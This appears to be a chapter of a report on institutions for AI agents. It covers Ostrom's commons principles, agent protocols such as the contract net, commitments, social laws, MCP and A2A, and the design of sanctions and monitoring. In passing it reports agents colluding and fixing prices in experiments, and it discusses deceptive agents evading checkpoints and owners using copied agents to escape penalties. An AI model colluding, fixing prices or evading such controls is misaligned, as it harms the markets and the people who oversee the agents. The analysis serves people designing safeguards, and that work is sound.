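Cox and colleagues reviewed 91 studies relevant to Ostrom's principles. They scored each study from 1 (highly unsupportive) to 5 (highly supportive), and the average was 3.73. Empirical studies were more supportive than theoretical ones. The three kinds of empirical study had averages from 3.50 to 4.04, while the nine theoretical studies averaged 2.33.

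They also coded 77 individual cases, recording whether each community had managed its resource successfully over the long term and whether it met each principle. They split three of the principles into two parts each. Many case descriptions did not cover every principle, so the totals in the table vary from principle to principle.

| Condition | Successes where present | Successes where absent |
|---|---|---|
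| Clear boundaries around users | 31 of 39 | 2 of 24 |
| Clear boundaries around the resource | 22 of 31 | 4 of 11 |
| Rules fit local conditions | 20 of 25 | 0 of 5 |
| Benefits in proportion to contributions | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| Users can help change the rules | 20 of 27 | 6 of 22 |
| Active monitors | 32 of 42 | 3 of 21 |
| Monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 |
| Graduated sanctions | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 |
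| Cheap conflict resolution | 26 of 34 | 2 of 8 |
| Government respects the right to organise | 28 of 41 | 3 of 10 |
| Nested layers | 27 of 40 | 4 of 11 |

Each condition was associated with more frequent success, and the association was statistically significant at the 5% level for all except nested layers. The strongest result was for monitors who are users or answer to them. In one Nepalese forest, villagers hired, paid and supervised their own guards. In the Dhulikhel forest, the local authorities paid the guards, villagers did not supervise them, and people were starting to take too much timber.

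These numbers are good evidence that the conditions and success go together, but weaker evidence that one causes the other. A community that meets one principle probably meets several, and the table cannot separate their effects. Causation can also run the other way. A study of 95 communities in India found that those with hired guards had forests in worse condition, apparently because villagers hired guards after their forests had begun to deteriorate.

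Cox and colleagues were at Indiana University, where Ostrom had her research workshop, and drew partly on the workshop's library. They tried to limit bias by following each author's conclusions over their own impressions when the two differed, and by taking the lower score when two coders disagreed about a study.

The field critics mostly wanted looser versions of the principles. Herders in the African Sahel, for instance, use overlapping zones and negotiate access as they go, which would be impossible under rigid boundaries. In one district of Zimbabwe, villagers preferred long negotiations to sanctions, and their cooperation over water drew on family ties, churches and savings clubs. Agents that belong to strangers have no such ties, so they would presumably depend more on formal sanctions than the villagers did.

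### Talk and punishment in the laboratory

In the token experiments, Ostrom and colleagues could change one condition at a time. In the basic version, the eight participants could not communicate and saw only the group's total after each round. Together they put more into the shared investment than the 64 tokens of the Nash equilibrium, so they did worse than theory predicted for selfish players.

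In another version, the participants met face to face after ten rounds, then returned to their terminals to decide in private. Joint returns rose substantially, although standard theory predicted no change because nobody could enforce a promise. Participants often kept their agreements, and when they could tell from the total that somebody had cheated, they scolded the unknown culprit at the next meeting.

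Other participants could not talk but could pay a fee to fine one another. They used fines heavily, mostly against people who had overinvested, though a few fines looked like revenge. Fining reduced overuse, but the group's returns fell substantially once fees and fines were subtracted. Groups that could talk and chose to adopt their own sanctioning system did best, earning 90% of the maximum after subtracting the few fines they imposed.

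A field experiment in Colombia compared this kind of agreement with a rule imposed from outside. Villagers who depended on local forests decided how long to spend harvesting. Those in five villages could talk between rounds, while those in five others were given a limit set at the best level for the group. They had a one in sixteen chance of being inspected and faced a penalty for exceeding the limit. The villagers under the limit harvested more than those who could talk.

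Part of the explanation could be arithmetic. If a penalty applies one time in sixteen, it has to be more than sixteen times the gain from cheating to deter a selfish person. But other studies have also found that outside regulation can displace voluntary cooperation. If so, a weak sanction *s* may lower the internal cost *d*, and adding a rule could make behaviour worse.

It is uncertain whether AI agents would react in these ways, because agents that could communicate defected together in one of Anthropic's games and fixed prices in another.

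### What carries over to AI agents

Several researchers have adapted Ostrom's principles to AI. *From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) treats them as "alignment operators", institutional mechanisms that make cooperation more likely by changing how people and AI agents in a firm interact. Garrido-Merchán restates all eight principles for shared AI resources such as data and computing power. Monitoring, for example, becomes auditing where data came from, how models behave and how much computing power members use.

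Monitoring seems the easiest to transfer to AI agents, because software can record every message and booking. Sanctions are harder to transfer, because a fine comes out of the principal's account and restrains the agent only if its training or instructions lead it to protect that account. Graduated sanctions also require recognising repeat offenders, which is difficult if an owner can copy or replace the agent.

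The principle that those affected should help change the rules raises the question of who counts as affected. Frey and colleagues argue that an institution is participatory only if everyone in it has some route to constitutional change. If each AI agent had a vote, an owner could win by launching more agents. Giving votes to principals instead avoids this, but shoppers who have no agent in the market would still have no say.

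That omission matters because a price cartel can also meet several of the principles. The two canneries know who belongs to it, can see each other's prices and can punish undercutting. Frey and colleagues note that researchers have applied Ostrom's approach to software pirates and hacker collectives as well.

Törnberg proposes seven principles specifically for institutions of AI agents, and illustrates them with agents that do scientific research:

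1. Agents that use a collective good must contribute to it. A journal could require operators to earn credits by reviewing papers before their agents submit any.
2. Authority is accountable and open to challenge. Editors record their reasons, and authors can appeal to someone independent.
3. Different functions stay separate. Reviewers judge whether a finding is sound without also deciding how much attention it deserves.
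4. Judgements come from varied and independent sources. Reviewers belong to different operators and, where possible, run on different families of models.
5. Criticism leads to correction. The journal rewards replication and links corrections to later papers that relied on the mistake.
6. People set the goals and the acceptable risks, and agents choose how to pursue the goals.
7. The institution monitors its own effects and revises its rules.

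The requirements to contribute and to keep authority accountable closely resemble Ostrom's. The fourth and fifth principles come from social epistemology, the study of how groups arrive at knowledge. They address the problem of a group that cooperates smoothly but still reaches the wrong answer, as Anthropic's four-agent groups often did. This problem matters less in managing a canal. If ten reviewers run on one model, their agreement may provide little more evidence than a single opinion.

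Törnberg warns that social science is "only a starting-point" here. Human institutions often rely on lasting identities and reputations, and agents may respond to incentives in unfamiliar ways. A credit system might lead to careless reviews or to operators approving one another's papers. He therefore wants researchers to run matched populations of agents under different rules and compare the results, an experiment that isn't possible with human villages. He also operates MoltJournal, a journal for research agents that uses five of the principles, but so far it only illustrates the proposal and does not test it.

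Ruan (2026), in *Governance by Design*, criticizes reliance on Ostrom for a different reason. Her framework, Ruan objects, concentrates on particular configurations of rules and does not systematically cover everything a society needs. Ruan draws on the sociologist Talcott Parsons, who held that every lasting society has to secure resources, pursue collective goals, integrate its members, and preserve and pass on its values (a function he called "latency"). Ostrom's eight principles do omit this last function, since none of them concerns how members learn or keep their values.

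Ostrom's wider theory does include norms. Cox and colleagues explain that her principles describe conditions under which trust and reciprocity can grow among "fallible, norm-adopting individuals". But the principles presuppose members of this kind. Garrido-Merchán makes the related point that they also presuppose a motive for contributing, which they do not explain.

A village can rely on families, neighbours and churches to teach values. An AI agent gets its dispositions from a developer's training and a principal's instructions, and both the developer and the principal may be outside the institution whose rules the agent is supposed to follow. The gap Ruan identifies is therefore more serious for AI agents than it was for Ostrom's farmers, and premise 4 depends on somebody filling it.

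Ruan found little sign that anyone was doing so. He divided Parsons's four functions into 64 smaller ones and checked them against public documents about OpenClaw, a large collection of agents that different people run independently on the internet. At most 19% were present, and provision for values and collective goals was weakest. The percentage depends on many yes-or-no judgements, and Ruan's sensitivity range is 17% to 30%.

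Ruan acknowledges that Parsons's theory has its own weakness. It assumes that societies tend towards integration, whereas a deceptive agent might treat every institution as an obstacle to get around. Ruan therefore uses the theory to specify what designers should build, and relies on economic penalties and cryptographic enforcement for agents that have not absorbed the values.

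## Interaction protocols and social laws

Ostrom's farmers could decide at their annual meeting what a vague rule meant. Software agents need more exact rules, which computer scientists have been designing since about 1980. Some are interaction protocols. Others are social laws, which forbid all agents from taking certain actions so that they do not obstruct one another. Both are relevant to premise 3, that rules can make harmless conduct an agent's best choice, although many designers assumed that agents would obey.

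### How the contract net shares out work

*The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) describes how computers in a network can share out tasks without a central scheduler. The computer that has a task is its manager, and the one that carries it out is the contractor. Any computer can take either role, and often has both at once in different contracts. The cannery's agent could use this protocol to find a lorry for 20 pallets of tomatoes.

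1. **Announcement.** The cannery's agent sends the haulage agents a message with four parts: who may bid, a short description of the job, what a bid must contain, and the deadline for bids.
2. **Bid.** Each eligible haulage agent ranks the job against others on offer. If the job suits it, the agent replies with the details that the announcement asked for, such as a price and a collection time.
3. **Award.** The cannery's agent ranks the bids. It can accept a satisfactory one immediately or wait for the deadline, and it sends the winner whatever information the job requires.
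4. **Report.** The contractor sends a final report with the result, and perhaps interim reports before that. The manager can stop the work early with a termination message, which also ends any subcontracts.

Both sides choose, and their criteria can differ. In Smith's simulation of a vehicle-tracking network, the managers looked for sensors spread across an area, while each sensor looked for the nearest manager to avoid communication problems.

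Smith also planned for common failures. If nobody bids, the manager can repeat the announcement and demand immediate replies to learn whether the other agents are busy, ineligible or uninterested. If a contractor breaks down, its manager can detect the failure and announce the task again. A manager that already knows the right contractor can award it the task directly. The contractor may then refuse and give a reason.

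Dishonesty is harder to deal with. Smith was writing about computers that cooperate on one problem, so he had no reason to guard against lies. The protocol does not stop a haulier's agent from offering a collection time it can't meet or reporting a delivery that never happened.

Even honest bidders can promise too much under Smith's protocol, which makes bids binding and lets an agent have several outstanding at once. If a haulier with one lorry wins three two-day jobs, all due to start on Monday, it does them in the order the awards arrived, and the last one starts on Friday. A selfish haulier might do the best-paid job first and drop the others. Later researchers dealt with this by setting in advance a fee that a contractor pays for backing out.

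Vidal points out in *Contract Net Task Allocation* that the protocol also leaves the price of a bid open. One simple option is to bid the marginal cost, which is the amount the new task adds to the total cost of the agent's tasks. If a lorry's existing route costs £400 and a detour for the tomatoes would raise this to £460, the bid is £60. But a haulier that believes no rival is passing nearby could ask for £150.

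Later standards had similar gaps. In 2000, the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA) specified a protocol in which one agent proposes an action and another accepts or rejects it. FIPA explicitly left out what happens when an agent cancels the action or the exchange ends abnormally.

### Commitments that others can check

*Flexible Protocol Specification and Execution* (Yolum and Singh, 2002) defines each message by its effect on commitments. This shows what an agent owes after sending a message, which a list of permitted messages doesn't. In a commitment, a debtor owes it to a creditor to bring about some condition. The commitment can also depend on another condition, as when a cannery's quote commits the cannery to ship tomatoes if the supermarket pays.

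The debtor discharges a commitment by bringing about the condition. It can also cancel the commitment, usually by taking on another in compensation, or delegate it to a new debtor. The creditor can release the debtor or assign the benefit to someone else.

*Tosca* (2017), a paper on putting commitments into operation, adds deadlines. In its example, the customer has ten units of time to pay after a quote, and the merchant then has five to ship. If the units are hours, a purchase of tomatoes might go as follows.

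| Hour | Event | The cannery's commitment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The cannery's agent quotes a price | Created: the cannery will ship if the supermarket pays by hour 10 |
| 7 | The supermarket's agent pays | Detached: the cannery now owes shipment by hour 12, whatever else happens |
| 11 | The cannery ships the tomatoes | Discharged: the cannery owes nothing more |

If the supermarket doesn't pay by hour 10, the commitment expires and nobody has broken a promise. If it pays but the cannery hasn't shipped by hour 12, the cannery has violated the commitment. If the cannery's agent finds at hour 9 that the warehouse is empty, it can cancel the commitment to ship and create one to refund the money, with its own deadline. Yolum and Singh treat any unconditional commitment still open at the end of an exchange as a sign of a violation.

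Having messages create commitments also gives agents more freedom than a fixed sequence. Yolum and Singh use the example of NetBill, a protocol for selling digital goods. The customer requests a quote, accepts it and receives the goods in encrypted form, then pays and receives the key. A merchant might prefer to send the goods first as a free trial, or a customer in a hurry might accept before hearing the price. A protocol that specifies only the order of messages would rule out both. With commitments, the parties can skip steps and still work out what each owes.

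Commitments are also easier to check than states of mind. Agent languages of the 1990s often defined a message by what its sender believed or intended. An agent could properly state that it had tomatoes in stock only if it believed this. But a trading partner can't inspect another firm's agent, and agents with different designs may have nothing comparable to a list of beliefs. Quotes, payments and shipments are public events. Under a commitment, the cannery owes the shipment whatever its agent believed or intended.

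The record still has to be accurate. If the cannery's agent reports a shipment and the supermarket's agent reports an empty loading bay, the definitions do not determine which to believe. Relying on missed deadlines also means detecting problems late. *Using Sub-Optimal Plan Detection to Identify Commitment Abandonment in Discrete Environments* (2019) presents a way to detect them earlier, by monitoring whether the debtor's actions still fit a plan that would meet its commitment. A lorry heading away from the depot might be a sign that they don't, but the method requires someone to observe the debtor's actions.

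Agents must also recognise who has the power to change a commitment. Only the creditor can release the debtor, but a busy agent may hear from many people. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) describes a test, set in a workplace chat, in which an agent has promised somebody an action and then sees a message that seems to cancel it. The message may be direct, second-hand or an automated notice. In some versions, the person who was promised the action still wants it and will confirm this if asked.

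Cancellation and delegation raise a more serious problem, because Yolum and Singh define both as actions the debtor can take without the creditor's consent. They leave restrictions on cancellation to each field of use. Without restrictions, a cannery could take the money and transfer its duty to a newly created agent that owns no tomatoes. A market would need to require the creditor's consent for delegation and penalize cancelling without compensation.

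### Laws that remove actions

A protocol governs what agents communicate, but agents can also get in one another's way without exchanging a message. In *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995) had in mind a plan to fill a building at Stanford University with about 100 mobile robots, each programmed by a different member of the department. No single programmer could anticipate every encounter, and robots that negotiated at every step would get little done. If every robot keeps to the right, they can avoid head-on collisions without negotiating.

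A social law can be defined as a set of constraints, each of which forbids all agents from taking a particular action in particular circumstances. Focal states are the situations that an agent may have to start from or reach. A law is useful if, for any two focal states *s* and *t*, an agent in *s* has a legal plan that is certain to take it to *t*, whatever the other agents do within the law.

Suppose three robots share a four-by-four grid. Each can move to a neighbouring square at every step, and none can sense the others. Without a law, a robot cannot plan a safe trip, because another might enter the same square at any moment. A ban on all movement would prevent collisions, but no robot would reach its destination.

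Shoham and Tennenholtz's first traffic law requires every robot to follow one loop through the whole grid without stopping. The numbers below show the order of the squares along the loop.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 4 (top) | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Row 3 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 6 |
| Row 2 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 5 |
| Row 1 (bottom) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

All the robots move at the same time, each to the next numbered square, so a robot on square 5 goes to square 6 and a robot on square 16 goes back to square 1. The gaps between them never change, so no two can meet. The law is useful because each robot can reach any square within 15 moves, but a robot on square 2 needs all 15 to reach square 1, right beside it. On a 100 by 100 grid, reaching an adjacent square can take 9,999 moves.

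Another of their laws also needs no sensors but gives the robots some choice of route. From square 3, a robot may take any shortest route to the top left corner, square 10, provided it stays out of the top row until it gets there. It then has to go right along the top row, down the last column and back to square 3, which completes a circuit of 12 moves. Two robots cannot collide while choosing their own routes, because the one that set off earlier is always closer to the corner. On a grid with *n* rows and *n* columns, a robot can reach any one destination within 4*n* moves. On the larger grid, that is 400 moves instead of 9,999, although a robot with several destinations may need several circuits.

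Shoham and Tennenholtz give a still looser law for robots that can detect others on adjacent squares, provided there are few robots for the size of the grid. The robots use a network of one-way lanes, and whichever robot reaches a junction first has priority. Under this law, a trip that would take *t* moves on an empty grid is guaranteed to take about *t* + 2*n* units of time.

A useful law must guarantee that every agent can achieve its goal, which is impossible when the goals exclude one another. Robots that want the same square can take turns, because each only has to reach its destination, not stay there. But no law could have guaranteed success to all three of the agents that Anthropic told to rewrite one program in different languages, because each needed a lasting result that excluded the other two.

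### Finding a law and choosing how strict to make it

Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that finding a useful law, or establishing that none exists, is NP-complete in the number of states an agent can be in. This means that a computer can check a proposed law fairly quickly, but every known method for finding one can take time that grows faster than any fixed power of that number.

The proof turns a well-known logic puzzle into the problem of designing a law. The puzzle is to set each variable to true or false so that every clause in a list, such as "*x* or *y* or not *z*", is true. In the law problem, each clause is a stage that an agent must pass, and each of its three terms is an action. The action *x* works only if the law forbids the action "not *x*", and "not *x*" works only if the law forbids *x*. A law that lets the agent pass every stage therefore also solves the puzzle, so a fast way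 to find such laws would be a fast way to solve these puzzles.

The result covers only the worst case, and designers need to find a law only once if the agents and their environment stay the same. The problem also becomes manageable when an agent's state divides into a few separate parts, such as a robot's position and the angle of its arm, and only a few laws affect each part. But richer models can be harder. According to *A Graph-Theoretical Perspective on Law Design for Multiagent Systems* (2025), the problems researchers have studied range in difficulty from NP-complete to beyond exponential time.

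AI agents in an open market may need a law to be found more than once, because their owners keep changing them. Shoham and Tennenholtz assumed that all the agents have the same possible actions. A new agent with an extra ability could invalidate a law that worked before, and somebody would then have to search for another. This is a problem for premise 5, that rules last as agents change.

A designer who finds several useful laws has to choose between them. Each prohibition helps an agent plan by making the other agents more predictable, but it also leaves that agent with fewer options. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (1998), in *Minimal Social Laws*, proposed choosing a useful law with as few constraints as possible, so that agents can adapt when their abilities or goals change.

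That is not always best when the environment is uncertain. *Social Laws for Multi-agent Coordination in Stochastic Environments* (2026) gives the example of a 10 mph speed limit for self-driving cars, which is very robust but makes every journey slow. The paper multiplies a law's robustness by the utility it guarantees an agent. If the slow limit has a robustness of 0.99 and guarantees a utility of 2, the product is 1.98. A faster limit with a robustness of 0.8 and a guaranteed utility of 5 would score higher, at 4.

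The faster limit looks better on these invented figures, but agents may value speed differently. An agent delivering urgent medicines would gain more from it than one delivering tinned food. Somebody still has to decide how much each party's interests count, because the mathematics of social laws does not determine this.

### When one agent ignores the law

On the earlier small grid, with its loop of 16 squares, a robot on square 14 needs to reach square 3, directly below it. The lawful route takes five moves and the shortcut takes one. A robot taking the shortcut will hit another only if there is one on square 2, which is about to move to square 3. If the other two robots are equally likely to be on any of the remaining 15 squares, the chance of a collision is 2 in 15, or about 13%.

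On average, the shortcut is worth taking if a collision sets the robot back by less than the equivalent of 26 moves. The robot it hits has obeyed the law and had no way to avoid the collision. Collisions can also happen without malice. If a robot's motor fails on square 3, the next robot along the loop will run into it.

Shoham and Tennenholtz recognised this weakness and left open how vulnerable such a society is to agents that break the law. *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains* points out that agents in this theory obey because their designers built them to, although an agent might do better by breaking a law that the others follow. Tennenholtz (1998) accepted that obeying some laws might be irrational when the agents have different designers.

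The problem affects some laws more than others. Keeping to the right is an equilibrium, as keeping to the left would be if everyone did it, but obeying the loop is not if collisions do the offender little harm. This suggests that social laws are most dependable where agents only need to coordinate, and least dependable in social dilemmas.

One response is to design laws for self-interested agents from the start. *A Truthful Multiunit Profit-Optimal Mechanism for Synthesizing Social Laws* (2026) treats the choice of a law as a form of auction among rational agents with private information. Without laws designed this way, the designer has to punish offenders or make the forbidden action impossible.

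### The agent protocols of 2026

The agent protocols in wide use in 2026 mostly let different companies' software connect. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, connects an agent to tools and data such as a stock database. A2A connects agents to one another. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, records what a buyer has authorised an agent to buy. ERC-8004 provides identities and public feedback.

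The table shows what each protocol covered in the specifications published by the end of 2025.

| | MCP | A2A | AP2 | ERC-8004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | The agent asks a server which tools it offers | Agents publish cards that describe them | Left to other protocols, such as A2A | A public register on a blockchain |
| Messages | Requests and replies in a standard web format | Messages, tasks and results in standard web formats | Signed mandates | Register entries and feedback |
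| Authentication | Optional, through a common web standard | Methods listed on the card, and signed cards | Digital signatures | Control of a blockchain account |
| Task states | Experimental | Submitted, working, waiting for input, completed, failed, cancelled, rejected | None | None |
| Obligations between agents | None | None | Records what the buyer authorised | None |
| Sanctions | None | None | None | None, apart from bad reviews |
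| Dispute settlement | None | None | Evidence, but no judge | None |

An A2A task works much like a direct award in the contract net. One agent picks another and sends it a task, which the recipient can either reject or accept and report progress on. But the task states are not commitments. "Working" does not establish that the cannery owes the supermarket a delivery by Tuesday, and "failed" does not distinguish a broken promise from bad luck. "Completed" is the contractor's own report, as it was in Smith's protocol.

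A record of who did the work may also not show who was responsible for it, especially when owners can copy agents. In *Beyond Named Mechanisms*, Gurney and Morstatter (2026) simulated 16 planning agents and an exact copy of each carrying out 64 tasks under three sets of rules. Under one, each copy was an independent supplier that owed the work and received the payment. Under another, the original's owner licensed the copy and kept the payment, while a temporary agent with no account owed and did the work. Under the third, the original and its copy shared the duty, and whichever did the job received the payment.

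The routes, checks and completion times were identical in all three runs. A customer with only the technical log could not tell whom to pursue if something went wrong. However, every task succeeded, so the simulation does not show how such disputes would turn out.

Companies can fill some of these gaps. A2A allows extensions, so a marketplace could require its members to specify a debtor, a creditor, a condition and a deadline for every task. Companies can also sign an ordinary contract that governs what their agents do. Agents that encounter each other for the first time on the open internet may have neither a shared extension nor a contract.

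AP2 goes furthest towards settling disputes. A signed mandate can show that the supermarket authorised its agent to spend up to £500 on tomatoes, which helps if the supermarket later denies the purchase. But the mandate cannot show whether half the tins arrived dented, so a payment company, the marketplace or a court has to decide that under rules outside the protocol.

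## Norms, sanctions and identity in artificial institutions

The agent protocols in wide use in 2026 contain no penalty for a broken promise beyond a bad review. A marketplace that wants a stronger penalty has to add it and make it work on agents that other companies built. Researchers study this problem in normative multi-agent systems, where agents can break the norms and somebody watches for breaches and responds to them.

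### Why some rules have to be breakable

Shoham and Tennenholtz could assume that robots would obey their traffic laws because the programmers all belonged to one university department. But when the cannery's agent asks to join an open marketplace, the operator cannot read its code or instructions, and the cannery may change both later. Pitt, Schaumeier and Artikis (2012) argue in *Axiomatisation of Socio-Economic Principles for Self-Organising Institutions* that violations, some deliberate and some accidental, are to be expected in an open system, which has no central controller and no common goal.

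They also separate three meanings of the word "can". Capability is what an agent is physically able to do, permission is what the rules allow, and institutional power is the ability to change somebody's official standing through a recognised act. Any agent is able to send a message announcing that a supermarket has lost its booking rights. If only the haulier's agent has the power to suspend customers, the same message from a rival supermarket has no effect. If the rules permit suspension only after a third breach and the haulier suspends a customer after the first, the suspension still counts, but the haulier has broken a norm.

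Regimentation removes an agent's ability to break a rule. The haulier's booking system could refuse any booking larger than a customer's confirmed orders. The haulier would then need no inspectors or fines, and the limit would work even on agents that never came back. But the haulier has to control every route to its lorries, because an agent that can book through a subcontractor escapes the limit. It also has to define forbidden bookings precisely enough for software to recognise them. And the software will refuse useful exceptions, such as a double booking on the day before a rail strike.

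A sanction leaves the choice with the agent. A supermarket facing a rail strike can book double and accept the charge, and a judge can deal afterwards with conduct that no program could have recognised, such as a misleading promise. But the haulier has to pay for monitoring, some honest agents will be penalised by mistake, and the harm comes before the penalty. A rich operator may also just pay the charge and carry on. Regimentation, which blocks the act in advance, is therefore better for irreversible harms that software can recognise. Sanctions are better for conduct that depends on circumstances, but they work only if the offender has something to lose and cannot escape.

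### An auction run as an institution

A marketplace can combine the two. In the 1990s, the computer scientists Pablo Noriega, Carles Sierra and their colleagues took Spanish fish auctions as the model for an electronic institution, a software environment where agents with different owners can do business. It has five main parts:

- a shared language, so that "lot" and "bid" mean the same to every agent
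- roles, such as buyer, seller and auctioneer, which determine what messages an agent may send
- scenes, which are separate conversations, each with its own protocol
- transitions, which link the scenes and control who can move between them and when
- norms, which make an action in one scene create a duty in another

An auction of 20 pallets of tomatoes might go through such an institution as follows.

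1. **Admission.** The supermarket's agent asks to enter as a buyer. An agent on the market's staff checks its registration and records a credit of £3,000, which the supermarket has paid in.
2. **Transition.** The agent moves on to the auction. Agents that have not gone through admission cannot follow it.
3. **Auction.** The auctioneer calls £2,800, then £2,700, and keeps going down until a buyer accepts. The supermarket's agent accepts at £2,500. If two buyers had accepted at once, the auctioneer would have raised the price and started down again.
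4. **Settlement.** The winning bid creates a duty to pay £2,500, and the agent cannot leave the institution until it has paid.

The institution's software relays every message, so it can enforce some rules by regimentation, for example by discarding a bid that arrives after the auctioneer has sold the lot. A buyer can still accept a price its credit does not cover, and the auctioneer then fines the buyer and offers the lot again.

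Pitt and colleagues mention two later tools from this line of research: ISLANDER, a language for specifying electronic institutions, and AMELI, a program for running them. Some recent experiments with language models use a governance graph, a similar map of permitted moves and penalties.

### Ostrom's principles as executable rules

Pitt and colleagues wanted institutions whose members could change the rules, unlike an auction house, where the owner sets them. They used Ostrom's principles for managing shared resources and wrote the first six in the Event Calculus, a logical language that records which facts each event starts or ends. The seventh, freedom from outside interference, held automatically because their simulation had no outside authority. They left the eighth, nested layers, for later work.

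The institution has ordinary members and three officers. A gatekeeper admits and excludes members, a monitor reports what members take, and a head allocates the resource and imposes sanctions. One rule gives an agent the power to demand a share if it is a member, has made no other demand in that round and has a sanction level of zero. An agent might ask for 50 units, be allocated 40 by the head, and take 50 anyway.

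1. If the monitor reports the excess, the agent's offence count rises from 0 to 1.
2. The head raises the agent's sanction level to 1, and the agent loses its power to demand.
3. The agent can appeal. If the appeal succeeds, the sanction level and the offence count both go back down.
4. Otherwise, the head later resets the sanction level to 0. The offence count stays at 1, so the next breach brings a heavier sanction.
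5. Once the sanction level reaches a threshold that the institution has chosen, the gatekeeper has permission to exclude the agent.

Members can also vote to change how the head divides the resource. Each member has one vote, and the head has a duty to declare the result that the votes support. Like the other duties, this is a norm that an officer could break.

### What happened when the rules were switched on

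Pitt and colleagues tested the rules on a simulated pool of at most 10,000 units. There were 100 members and 20 outsiders, half of whom took from the pool without the right to. When members were free to ask for what they wanted, each demanded 50 units on average in nine rounds out of ten, so together they demanded about 4,500 a round. Replenishment varied, and in lean periods it added no more than 3,500. An institution failed if the pool ran dry or no members were left. The researchers ran each combination of rules 100 times, for up to 500 rounds.

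In one set of runs, every member obeyed the rules. In another, half the members could take up to 20% more than their allocation, and 5% of members took the wrong amount by accident. The last column of the table shows the total the agents took from the pool, out of a theoretical maximum of about 2,002,000 units.

| Members | Principles in use | How long the institutions lasted | Units taken |
|---|---|---|---|
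| All obey | Boundaries | All failed after about 140 rounds | 597,000 |
| All obey | Boundaries, allocation rules | A fifth lasted more than twice as long | 780,000 |
| All obey | Boundaries, allocation rules, voting | All lasted 500 rounds | 1,993,000 |
| Half may overuse | Boundaries, allocation rules, voting | Four fifths failed before round 140, the rest not long after round 300 | 765,000 |
| Half may overuse | The same, plus monitoring | Very few failed | 1,000,000 |
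| Half may overuse | The same, plus graduated sanctions | None failed | 1,537,000 |
| Half may overuse | The same, plus appeals | Very few failed | 1,581,000 |

The researchers chose how many members would be prone to overuse, so compliance was partly set in advance. They tracked how many agents remained active, not how many obeyed. With monitoring alone, the institutions expelled members after a first reported offence and lost far more than 50 of their 100 members, including many who had made honest mistakes. Graduated sanctions gave offenders a chance to reform, and many more stayed. With appeals, still more stayed, although the head sometimes excused deliberate overuse, which gave the offender less reason to change.

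Monitoring could also ruin an institution. Each check on a member used up 50 units, as much as a member's typical demand. Checking one member in ten used 500 units a round, about an eighth of the most the agents could take per round. When every member was honest, this level of checking emptied the pool before round 150 in all 100 runs. When half were prone to deliberate overuse and nobody made mistakes, it saved 70 institutions out of 100, while checking one member in a hundred saved none.

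Pitt and colleagues conclude that the six principles are necessary and sufficient for lasting institutions of this kind. That seems too strong, since their own results show that monitoring can be harmful. The benefit of voting is also uncertain, because members voted every round, while the outside party that replaced them in other runs reconsidered the allocation method only every 50 rounds. The improvement may have come from more frequent decisions rather than from participation. The simulations also assumed that the monitor never misreported what it saw. Excluded agents could never return, which is an optimistic assumption for software.

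### The arithmetic of deterrence

Suppose an agent has no scruples about breaking a rule and gains 2 by doing so, and the monitor catches one breach in ten. To deter the agent, the sanction has to exceed the gain divided by the chance of detection, which is 20 here. If the monitor catches only one breach in a hundred, the sanction has to exceed 200.

The same calculation applies to the simulated pool. An overuser gained at most about 10 units a round, and under graduated sanctions it lost five rounds of demands, or about 225 units, for a first reported offence. The expected loss is 22.5 units if one member in ten is checked, well above the gain, but only 2.25 units if one in a hundred is checked. A calculating agent would therefore have reason to overuse the pool at the lower checking rate. The simulated agents did not make this calculation, because they followed set tendencies and revised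 them after a sanction.

False accusations raise the required sanction. If the monitor also wrongly accuses an honest agent 2% of the time, breaking the rule raises the chance of punishment from 2% to 10%. Only this difference of 8 percentage points deters violations, so the sanction has to exceed 2/0.08 = 25. At that level, each honest agent loses an average of 0.5 a round to wrongful sanctions.

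An agent also cannot lose more than it has. If its account holds 12, a fine of 21 takes only 12, and the expected loss is 1.2. A larger fine won't help, so the rule needs a better monitor. Exclusion can deter an agent with an empty account if it values future trade. If each round of trading is worth 3, a seven-round ban costs the agent 21.

None of this works if an agent's owner can abandon and replace it for free. The owner collects the 2, drops the agent if it is caught, and starts another under a new name. The sanction then doesn't deter the owner unless the owner is liable or the market holds a deposit above 20. A market could make every newcomer wait seven rounds before trading, so that an owner who starts a new agent loses as much as under the ban, but honest newcomers would also lose 21.

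### Copies, mergers and new names

Premise 5 is that rules and ethics last as agents change and multiply. For rules to last, an agent's duties and penalties must follow it through changes that no human trader undergoes.

An owner can defeat even a deposit by copying its agent. Suppose the owner pays one deposit of 21, which is enough to deter a single agent, and runs ten copies under it. If each copy breaks the rule once, together they gain 20. The chance that the monitor catches at least one of them is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, so the owner expects to lose only about 13.7. The deposit would have to exceed about 31 to deter ten copies, and about 100 to deter fifty.

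Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, describe the same problem with permissions. An agent that may spend 100 units produces two modified copies. If each copy inherits its parent's full permission, the pair can spend 200, although checking either copy alone would reveal nothing wrong. Under their protocol, each copy receives a share of its parent's remaining permission, so copying does not increase the total.

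When an updated agent replaces an old one, the protocol's central ledger retires the old one and activates the new one in a single step, so a crash cannot leave both able to spend. If the owner restores last week's version, the ledger treats it as a new agent and does not give back money already spent. Revoking an agent's permission also stops its descendants, including any that were offline at the time. Debts would need similar treatment, or the cannery could escape a promise by restoring a version of its agent from before it made the promise.

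A prototype gave the expected answer in all 32 test cases on each of two set-ups, but it did not check who sent each request, which a real system would have to do. The guarantees also hold only for actions that pass through the protocol's own checkpoints. These checkpoints are a form of regimentation and have its usual weakness, which is that an agent may find a way to avoid them.

Merging agents is harder to handle. Zhu and Wang's protocol leaves out merging authority, and lets agents cooperate only on actions that fit within a single permission, either existing or newly issued. Company law has a precedent for debts. In Delaware, for example, the company that survives a merger takes on the debts of both. Without a similar rule, an agent with a bad record could merge into one with a clean record and leave its penalties behind.

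Even the number of parties depends on the rules. In the simulation by Gurney and Morstatter, the same jobs involved 40 economic participants when each copy counted as a supplier and 24 when the copies were licensed. The temporary agents that owed the work under the licence had no accounts, so fining them would have taken nothing.

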